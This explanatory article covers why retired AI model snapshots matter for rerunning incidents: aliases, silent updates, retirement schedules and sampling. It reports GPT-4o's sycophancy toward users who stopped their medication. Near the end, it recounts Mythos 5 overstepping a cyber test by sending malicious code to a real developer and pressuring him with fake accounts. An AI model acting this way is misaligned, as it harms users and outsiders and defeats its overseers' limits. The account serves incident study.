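# Preserving Retired AI Models So That Past Incidents Can Be Rerun

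## What a model snapshot is and what it means to rerun an incident

Preserving a retired AI model means keeping a runnable copy of a model that its developer has withdrawn from service. One use for such copies is investigating incidents, which are events in which an AI system, in public use or under test, caused harm or behaved in a way its developer did not intend. An investigator who has the model can give it the same inputs again, count how often the behaviour recurs and look for what triggers it; otherwise, the investigator has to work from whatever text people happened to save. Models do not stay in service for long. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of its withdrawn Claude models, Claude Opus 4.1 left service on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in its identifier.

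In an invented case, a woman who takes an antidepressant tells a chatbot that the tablets leave her tired and that her doctor doesn't listen. They talk for an evening, and in its ninth reply the chatbot writes that she knows her own body best and that stopping the tablets would be reasonable to try. She stops that night, and two weeks later she is in hospital. Six months after that, the complaint reaches an investigator, who has only the transcript, with the app's name and a date at the top. The investigator wants to know whether the ninth reply was unusual or something the chatbot wrote regularly, and what in the conversation or the product led to it.

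### Weights, snapshots and aliases

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with code that does arithmetic on them. The model learns the weights in training, and the weights and code together determine how it responds. The weights do not ordinarily change while people use the model, so the woman's conversation did not change them. A developer who wants different behaviour usually trains the model further, which produces a different set of weights. A snapshot is one version of a model with its weights fixed.

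Developers usually identify a snapshot by a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is a model name that the developer can point to a different snapshot at any time. Google says aliases such as gemini-flash-latest are "hot-swapped" with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved its chat-latest alias to a newer model on October 7, 2026, and again on November 24. Two logs labeled "chat-latest", one from early October and one from December, therefore come from different models.

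A model ID does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which also has no date, is itself a snapshot. The company changed its naming scheme between the two. Product names identify a model even less reliably. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and in its service for programmers on May 28, 2026, without changing the name, so a transcript labeled "GPT-5.5 Instant" could come from before or after the update.

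These updates become a serious problem for an investigator when they are silent. A silent update is a change to a model or its surrounding system under the same name, without notice precise enough to identify the change. Silent updates often come with some notice. For example, the changelog entries for chat-latest give the day of each change, which helps, but the entries themselves don't identify the snapshot that the name now refers to.

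### From a message to an answer

A lot of other software sat between the app the woman typed into and the model's weights. A typical service combines her message with the earlier conversation and the app company's standing instructions, which she never sees. It may add notes saved from previous chats or web search results. A router may choose which of several models answers. Filters may check both her message and the reply, and block or replace either. All of this, along with the running code and the hardware, makes up the serving system, which is everything besides the weights that shapes an answer.

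The model processes text as tokens, short chunks of about four characters in English, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The serving system picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

A fixed snapshot can therefore behave differently from one month to the next. Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind a model identifier constant, but warns that the router, the safety classifiers (filters that look for dangerous content) and the sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Larger changes can also happen under a constant name. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, understood images, and advised customers who send images to run their tests again.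 If the woman had photographed her pill bottle for one of these models on September 24, she might have received a different reply to the same photograph two days later. An outsider cannot tell from the changelog entry whether the fix changed the weights or only the code around them.

Repeating the medication case faithfully therefore requires the snapshot, but the snapshot may not be enough. If the app's hidden instructions told the chatbot to affirm whatever users feel, those instructions could matter as much as the weights.

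### Deprecated, retired and deleted

People often call an old model "gone", which can mean several things, and whether an investigation can go ahead depends on which of them is true.

| State | Can customers use the model? | Do the weights exist? | Is a rerun possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated | Yes, until an announced date | Yes | Yes, for anyone with ordinary access |
| Retired | Not through the ordinary service | Perhaps | Only if someone kept the weights and can run them |
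| Deleted | No | No copy remains | No |

Companies use slightly different terms. Anthropic uses "deprecated" and "retired" much as the table does, and requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown" and defines it as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard service.

Retiring a model means no longer offering it to customers, and developers do it largely because every model on offer ties up computers and staff. They can still keep the weights on a disk. OpenAI notes that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which would be impossible if shutdown destroyed the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *An update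 on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* concerns a model that the company retired in January 2026 but did not delete, in keeping with that promise.

A model can also be retired on one platform while it is still available on another, because other companies sell access to it on their own timetables. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own platform on April 20, 2026. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* set the shutdown there for August 23 and restricted the model to existing customers until then. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives November 13 as the end date in several AWS regions. An investigator whose requests to Anthropic failed in June could still have reached the model through another provider, though the serving system would not have been quite the same.

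### Reading the record, rerunning, and changing one thing

Suppose first that the investigator can only read the transcript. It shows what the woman wrote, what the chatbot replied and in what order. If the transcript is genuine, the ninth reply shows that the chatbot gave the advice, but not how typical that reply was. In *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, the nonprofit research group TAIRC proposes a standard that is about right. An institution that cannot identify the version of a model may report that an output appeared on a certain date, but it should not present the output as a stable property of the model.

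The transcript also doesn't show why the chatbot gave the bad advice. The woman had complained about her doctor two messages earlier, and that may have influenced the advice. But the chatbot might equally have written much the same thing to anyone who mentioned side effects.

A rerun means running the same snapshot again on the inputs of the incident, either unchanged or with one condition altered. In the unchanged form, the investigator loads the conversation up to the point just before the ninth reply, has the model write that reply again, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. If 22 of the hundred replies encourage the woman to stop taking the tablets, the original reply was not a rare accident. Starting further back is possible, but the results are harder to interpret because her later messages answered replies that the model may not give again. Someone also has to decide which replies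 count as encouragement, and a vague rule will make the count unreliable.

In the altered form, the investigator removes the complaint about the doctor, leaves every other word in place, and runs another hundred. If the count falls from 22 to 4, the complaint was a large part of the cause. The investigator can do the same with the app's hidden instructions, if they are available, or switch off a safety filter. Changing one thing at a time isolates the cause; if the snapshot changed too, nobody could tell which difference mattered. For the same reason, running the conversation on the company's current model tests that model and is not a rerun.

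Researchers already work this way on models in the laboratory. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single sample of a model's written reasoning is an inadequate basis for claims about what caused its answer. In one experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions 100 times with a hint in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and 100 times without the hint. The researchers selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each, they found a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A person reading only that reasoning would have seen no sign of the hint's influence. The researchers could detect it because they could run the same model with and without the hint.

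### Why a rerun gives a rate and seldom the same words

The investigator should not expect a rerun to reproduce the ninth reply word for word. The serving system draws each token at random according to probabilities the model computes, a process called sampling. Suppose that after the words "you could try", the token "talking" has a probability of 60% and "stopping" a probability of 2%. Most draws will pick "talking", and the reply will go on to suggest a doctor. About one in fifty will pick "stopping", and the rest of the reply will build on that word.

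Many services have had a temperature setting that controls how readily the system picks less probable tokens. At zero it always picks the most probable one, yet the same input often still produces different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". They diverged because of small rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. With modified code, Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts. An outside investigator usually has no such control over a company's servers, and the temperature setting is disappearing. OpenAI does not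 let customers change it for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its programming interface dated October 21, 2026.

So a failure to reproduce the exact text is no evidence that the transcript is false. The useful quantity is how often the behaviour occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that an output sampled for that query shows a given behaviour. Sampling many outputs for the same query gives an estimate of this probability. Jones and colleagues found that for many queries it is small but not zero, often below 1%.

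Rare behaviour can take many reruns to detect. If the behaviour has probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 1% with a single rerun, about 63% with a hundred, and about 95% with 300. Even if none of a hundred reruns encourages the woman to stop her tablets, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Similarly, the count of 22 in a hundred is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 15% to 31%. Rare behaviour is worth testing for when a product has many users, because advice that appears once in 10,000 similar conversations will appear about a hundred times in a million of them.

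### What stands in the way

In the medication case, the investigator's first difficulty is that the name at the top of the transcript is the app's. The company may have changed the model behind the app, or the instructions around it, several times in six months. TAIRC describes a public agency that tests a model on a Friday, repeats the test on the Monday and gets materially different answers. The provider may have updated the model, redirected an alias to a different version, or revised a safety policy or the model's access to tools. The difference may also be due to chance or a flaw in the test. Without a record of versions, the agency cannot tell which explanation is right. Some services provide a partial clue. OpenAI, for example, can attach a "system fingerprint" to an answer, and a different fingerprint indicates that the company has changed something on its side. But the fingerprint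 does not show what changed, and an ordinary user of a chat app would not have saved one anyway.

Even if the investigator identifies the snapshot, it may already have been retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, so a model with no announced end date at the time of the conversation could be out of service well before the complaint arrives.

Retirement would be a smaller problem if other people held copies. Macar and colleagues worked with models whose weights anyone can download and keep, so later researchers can repeat their experiments even if the developers withdraw the models. Most of the leading commercial models have closed weights, meaning that only the developer holds them and everyone else must use the model through the developer's service. The essay *AI model history is being lost* argues that when such a model is retired, it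 is no longer available for research or accountability. The investigator then depends on the company, which may be the subject of the complaint, to perform the rerun or grant structured access, which lets approved outsiders study a model in defined ways without receiving its weights.

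## How the model behind an incident changes or disappears

A developer can withdraw a model or change the model behind a name. A change is harder to notice than a withdrawal, because the service still returns ordinary-looking answers, whereas requests to a withdrawn model's name fail. An investigator who puts the woman's conversation to the same app six months later may believe this is a rerun when a different model is replying.

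### How aliases move

OpenAI often changes the model that its chat-latest alias points to. The company's changelog contains six entries for the alias between May 5 and November 24, 2026, 23 to 62 days apart. OpenAI tells customers that the snapshot behind the name "will be regularly updated" and recommends its other models for finished products. It has also changed how it chooses the snapshot. In May the alias pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and since August it has pointed to the latest model available to certain paying subscribers. An app company that chose chat-latest in the spring would have received all of these changes without editing its own code.

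Companies use aliases because, as TAIRC points out, they let customers receive improvements without rebuilding anything, whereas a fixed snapshot keeps its known faults.

Aliases cause investigators much less trouble when the developer also offers the old snapshot under a dated name. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI moved the names gpt-realtime-mini and gpt-audio-mini to snapshots from December 2025, and told customers which dated names to use for the previous snapshots, from October. Somebody investigating an incident from early January could look up the change, see that the alias had pointed to the October snapshot, and request that snapshot directly. This works only while the older snapshot stays in service, and *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI's forum post about shutdowns in 2026, already lists the October version of gpt-audio-mini. An outsider cannot do this with chat-latest, because the changelog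 entries give no dated name for the earlier snapshot.

An undated name also does not always point to the newest snapshot. In a list that a developer posted in the same forum thread, the name gpt-4o points to the August 2024 snapshot, although OpenAI had released another that November. An investigator who chose the snapshot by release date alone would have rerun the incident on the wrong one.

How much a notice helps depends on what the developer puts in it. When OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for programmers in February 2026, it said that the model and its weights were unchanged, which is what an investigator needs to know. The November 5, 2024, entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records only that the company had updated GPT-4o mini for certain groups of users. Some of the vagueness comes from technical difficulty rather than secrecy. After updating GPT-4o in August 2024, OpenAI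 wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem.

Developers sometimes disclose a change in their release notes only weeks after making it. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning before it answered, and it mistakenly included the "Extended" setting, which users choose when they want more thorough answers. OpenAI explained the mistake in a release note dated February 4. A user who got a careless answer from the Extended setting in mid-January would have had no reason to suspect that the setting had changed.

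### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a model changing while keeping the same name is GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling out an update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The release note for April 25 mentioned memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Earlier updates to the model had also left its name unchanged.

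The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes the model praising users who wrote that they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines that celebrated hunger.

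OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of why an update to GPT‑4o made the model more sycophantic. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so in general. OpenAI's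 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some staff who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The company did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle.

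By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So a transcript from that week labeled "GPT-4o" could come from the earlier model, the updated model, or the updated model with corrective instructions. Even the exact date doesn't identify the version for April 24 and April 28, because OpenAI was still switching users between versions on those days.

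If the woman in the medication case had been using ChatGPT that weekend, an investigator would want to run her conversation on the version that OpenAI withdrew and on the one before it. If the withdrawn version encouraged her to stop the tablets in 40 of 100 runs and the earlier one did so in 5, the update would be the likely cause. To test OpenAI's own explanation, that several harmless changes combined badly, the investigator would also need versions trained with each change separately. OpenAI wrote in its post that it often tests many small adjustments independently before combining them, so such versions may have existed inside the company.

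Outsiders, however, never got a fixed copy of even the version that the public used. On the day of the release, the update was available in ChatGPT but not through the API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). The API did have an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, that followed the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o. When OpenAI updated the model in March 2025, it said it planned to bring those improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks". Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that it still had not done so more than a year later. The newest dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 20, 2024, five months before the sycophantic update, and OpenAI's list of coming shutdowns contains no later one. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17, 2026.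 It did not say in either of its posts on the episode whether it had kept the withdrawn weights.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale six weeks later, when OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model on June 6, 2025, less than a week after releasing it. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but OpenAI's automatic monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Withdrawing a faulty version quickly is right for users, but it also means that the versions with the most obvious faults tend to be in service for the shortest time, and outside researchers have only days to study them.

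### When a different model answers

In September 2025, a ChatGPT conversation could start with one model and continue with another. OpenAI had announced on September 2 that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o complained that its replies had changed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that the company was testing a safety routing system. According to his statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), the system works message by message and may temporarily switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation turns to a sensitive or emotional topic.

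This matters for incident research because the router diverted the messages most likely to appear in a complaint. In the medication case, GPT-4o might have written the first eight replies and GPT-5 the ninth. An investigator who relied on the model name at the top of the screen would then rerun the ninth reply on GPT-4o, and even a hundred reruns would not measure the model that wrote it. The router might instead have missed her message. The failure would then lie partly in the routing, and testing either model alone would not reveal that.

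Users could find out which model had replied, but only if they checked. Turley wrote that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. A participant in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted the company as saying that a note reading "Used GPT-5" sometimes appears under a rerouted reply. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported at the time that users could not turn the routing off and that it was not particularly clear when a switch happened. Someone who copied only the text of a conversation into a complaint could easily omit the note.

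OpenAI also changed which model it sent distressed users to. On October 3, 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. It then began sending distressed users of its non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant instead of to a reasoning model. Two conversations that started with GPT-4o, one in late September and one in mid-October, could therefore have received their most serious replies from different models.

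An old conversation can also switch to a different model when a user reopens it. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, and existing conversations with them automatically continued on newer models, such as GPT-5.3 Instant. A user who reopened one of these chats in April to ask why the chatbot had given certain advice would have received an explanation from a different model than the one that gave the advice.

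### What a change in behaviour proves

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to TAIRC's summary, the versions behaved quite differently, with some scores going up and others going down. Many people took the study as evidence that the models were getting worse.

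Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this confused behaviour with capability. A model's capability is what it can do when suitably prompted, and its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. In the study, for example, the later version's computer code seemed to run less often, but it did better once the researchers corrected superficial formatting. If a model starts putting extra marks around its code, a test that runs the raw text will fail, even if the code is as good as before.

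The objection is sound, and it limits what anyone can conclude from comparing two snapshots. It matters less for most incident investigations, because they are about behaviour. If a model's advice changes from "see your doctor" to "trust your instincts", it makes little difference to the patient that the model could still have produced the better answer. The objection does matter when an investigator tries to explain the change, because a higher rate of bad advice after an update doesn't by itself show what caused it.

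Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare the two versions because they had access to both at the same time. OpenAI listed the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 for shutdown on October 23, 2026, so settling the dispute by running new prompts on the old models would now require OpenAI's help.

A dated model name makes a comparison more trustworthy, but outsiders still rely on the developer to keep the snapshot constant. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate other AI agents. Eight runs in May 2026 gave an average score of 1.176 on a measure the researchers call coupling. In June they repeated the procedure eight times under the same model name and got exactly zero every time. They concluded that a silent model update was the only plausible explanation.

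That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The difference between the two months is far too large to be chance, but eight identical zeros could also mean that something broke the scoring, such as a small change in the format of the model's answers. A change in the serving system could have caused such a problem without any change to the weights. The researchers checked that their procedure and the model name were the same, but they could check little else from outside the company.

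### How developers retire models

Unlike silent updates, retirements follow a published timetable. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those adapted for chat or programming. Notice for preview models can be as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it, which could matter for incident research because a dangerous fault is one of the likelier reasons to do so.

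The table gives some recent and upcoming dates. The dates for Anthropic and Google come from a list in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026). Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues compiled that list in July 2026, mainly from the companies' own pages.

| Developer | Model | Date of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, snapshot of May 2024 | October 23, 2026 |
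| OpenAI | o3 | December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, snapshots of August and November 2024 | January 14, 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | October 28, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 3 | January 5, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 24, 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 1, 2026 |
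| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 20, 2026 (planned) |

OpenAI's dates apply to its API. The May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was gone from the company's list of upcoming shutdowns by November, which suggests that the October shutdown went ahead. GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months when it is shut down. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-5 and o3 exactly six months ahead, but on October 14, 2026, it gave only three months' notice for the last GPT-4o snapshots. That is half the notice OpenAI promises in its policy for generally available models, and the list contains no reason for the difference.

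The same dates apply to fine-tuned versions, which are copies of a model that a customer has trained further on its own examples. If the company behind the medication app had fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations about health, its version would stop working when the original did. The company would still have its training examples, but it couldn't recreate its version without the original model.

Consumers usually get less notice than programmers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes how unhappy many users were to lose it. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT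 on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Some business customers kept access inside their customised chatbots until April 3.

The GPT-4o snapshots that remained in the API were not much help to somebody investigating an incident in ChatGPT. They dated from 2024, and ChatGPT users in the summer of 2025 had been using a later version. The closest public equivalent was chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed four days after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had stressed in January that nothing was changing in the API, which was true for most programmers.

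Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, a third of OpenAI's standard period. Google's retirement dates can change. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) found that Google's April release notes gave October 16, 2026, as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a later schedule gave October 20. A four-day difference hardly matters, but it shows that an investigator should check the current schedule instead of relying on an old copy.

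Other models besides Claude 3 Haiku have stayed on another company's platform after their developer retired them. Ku and Siddiqui report that Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on February 19, 2026, and that Google Cloud set later shutdown dates for both. As they argue, a record of which model produced an answer should include the service that ran it and the date, since the version name doesn't show where the model is still available.

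### How much is already out of reach

In a 2026 study, Siddiqui calculated the time from release to retirement for 22 retired models from three providers. Half lasted less than about 16.4 months, and 17 lasted less than two years. The shortest lifespan was 3.9 months and the longest was 40.3 months. Ku and Siddiqui later recalculated these figures from the original data and got the same results.

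The sample is small and omits some retirements. Release dates are less certain than retirement dates, because a model can reach different services at different times. The sample also leaves out models that are still in service, a bias the paper does not discuss. Some of those models will stay in service for a long time, so the typical model may last longer than the retired models listed.

Even so, the figure allows a rough estimate of how many incidents are investigated after the model has gone. Suppose that a model is in service for *L* months, that incidents happen at an even rate, and that each investigation begins *T* months after the incident, where *T* is less than *L*. Incidents in the model's last *T* months of service, a share of *T*/*L*, will be investigated after it has gone. With a life of 16.4 months and a delay of six months, as in the medication case, that is 37% of incidents.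 With a delay of a year, it is 73%. In practice, incidents don't happen at an even rate and models' lifetimes vary, but the calculation shows how much the share depends on the delay. Complaints that go through a regulator or a court can easily take a year to reach somebody able to run a test.

Wolfrath and colleagues studied how model retirement affects medical research. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work published between January 2022 and March 2026 that applied a specific language model to a medical task. They used a model to extract the names of these language models from the abstracts. Two people checked a sample of 50 and found the extraction about 96% accurate. For the 50 most common models, the team then compared each paper's publication date with the model's retirement date.

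There were 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. The model had already been retired in only 2.9% of mentions, but the share was much higher for some models. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it, so readers could not have repeated the work through Anthropic's service. Peer review can take up much of a model's time in service, so a model may be retired before the paper is published.

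The share is probably higher now. When the team collected its dates, OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for GPT-4o, the second most common model in the study, so none of its roughly 1,300 mentions counted. OpenAI has since set the date for January 14, 2027, so mentions in papers published after January 14, 2025, now count. If all the GPT-4o mentions counted, the share would be about 56%. Leaving aside changes to other models, the current share is therefore between 41.6% and about 56%. The team's extraction tool ran on gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is also due to shut down on January 14, 2027.

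The study could overstate or understate the problem. It used only abstracts, so it missed more exact model names in the full papers. It also left out papers that said only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", whose models would be hardest to identify. It treated every model as unchanged until retirement, so its figures do not account for silent updates. However, a developer that kept the weights could still repeat an experiment after the model was retired.

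*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) reports how many models from one of Sarkar's studies were still available about two months after it was run. The study had tested how consistently various models could identify the structure of a prompt, using a single commercial service that hosts open models. The measurements ran from May 30 to June 11, 2026. On August 17, Sarkar sent new requests to all 15 models named in the study and found that the provider had retired ten of them, in two batches on June 16 and July 15. Four of the eight models in the main results were no longer available, including the one in second place.

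These models had open weights, so people may still be able to run them even after one service has dropped them. Sarkar could also repeat much of the analysis without the models, because the study had saved 293 of their raw outputs. But Sarkar could not establish why one DeepSeek model had never returned a usable answer. An earlier version of the study had concluded that the whole DeepSeek family was inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that the cause was a 60-second limit on requests in the study's own software. Trying the same model again with a longer limit could have tested this, but the provider had already retired it, so Sarkar withdrew the original claim. Running the downloadable weights on another service would not have settled the question either, because the fault might have been in how the first provider ran the model.

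All three studies count models or research papers, not incidents, so they don't show how many past incidents can no longer be rerun. The share could be higher than for papers, because researchers often choose a dated snapshot and write its name down, while someone harmed in a chat app rarely knows which model was replying. Consumer apps are also where silent updates, rerouting and two-week retirements have happened. But the share could be lower, because some incidents come to light within hours, when the model may still be in service and somebody who acts at once can test it. In April 2025, people who noticed the flattery on the Friday had until Monday or Tuesday to test the model.

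## What a rerun shows that a transcript or a newer model cannot

An investigator who has the original model can measure how often a behaviour recurs, find what triggers it, and test whether a proposed fix would have prevented the incident. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, worked on such questions after an incident with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. It could do so because it still had access to the model as well as the transcripts.

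### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI models can break into computer systems. Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with the internet connected and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

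In the transcript, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The model may have attacked because it mistakenly believed that the maintainer was fictional, in which case it would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. Somebody with only the transcript could not check whether this explanation is correct.

### What AISI changed in the replay

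In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by rerunning the model. On a long task, a model's record of its work eventually outgrows the amount of text it can take in, so it writes a summary and continues from that. The AISI team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access used information from the original transcript to produce the responses of websites and tools, so nothing the model did reached a real person.

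The 16 edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. One was a note that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. Others were statements that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainer was not an authorised target. The team ran the model 25 times with no edits, 25 times with two, and so on in steps of two up to 16, for a total of 225 runs.

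Mythos 5 did not attack less often as the evidence accumulated, and even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every run. If mistaken identity had caused the attack, the attacks should have become less frequent. When the team asked the model directly, after about four edits it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. So the model could reach the right answer when asked and still continue the attack while working on the task.

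A blunter change had a large effect. When the team added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done, the model continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. The researchers still found those three runs concerning, although they noted that such an instruction would usually come from the user or the operator, not from the model's own summary. The summary also still listed the attack among the model's next steps.

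Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it tended to reach whichever conclusion let it continue the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was fictional, and found no bad arguments that the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which is common among real programmers. Mythos 5 also concluded that the maintainer was fictional more often as the attack went on, even though another AI model judged that the new information pointed the other way in 18 of 25 runs. It is still unclear why training produced this tendency. AISI did not have the details of Anthropic's training, and reruns could not supply them.

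### When one run gives the wrong impression

Anthropic had already changed its mind about other incidents after rerunning parts of them. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real outside systems during its security tests. It described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, after a fuller investigation that included reruns, it concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards the conclusion that the internet was simulated. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements.

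One of these cases shows that a single transcript can be too reassuring. An internal research model broke into outside systems, worked out that they were real, and stopped at once. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. The model may therefore have stopped the first time by luck, though someone reading only the transcript would reasonably give it credit for stopping.

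A rerun can also mislead people who forget where it started. AISI's replay began with the attack already under way, so it measured how often Mythos 5 continues an attack, not how often it begins one. To get a broader measure, the institute built 100 simulated security exercises, each beginning after several failed attempts at the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of 500 runs.

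### Testing a fix on the model that failed

After an incident, a company usually announces a change meant to prevent another. If the change alters the model's input, only a rerun on the original model can show whether it would have prevented the first incident.

Anthropic tried adding a reminder in reruns of a separate incident from its own tests, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Researchers restarted the run at points close to the harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when this reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The original run contained 1,881 actions, so there is little reason to expect a single reminder at the beginning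 would have been enough.

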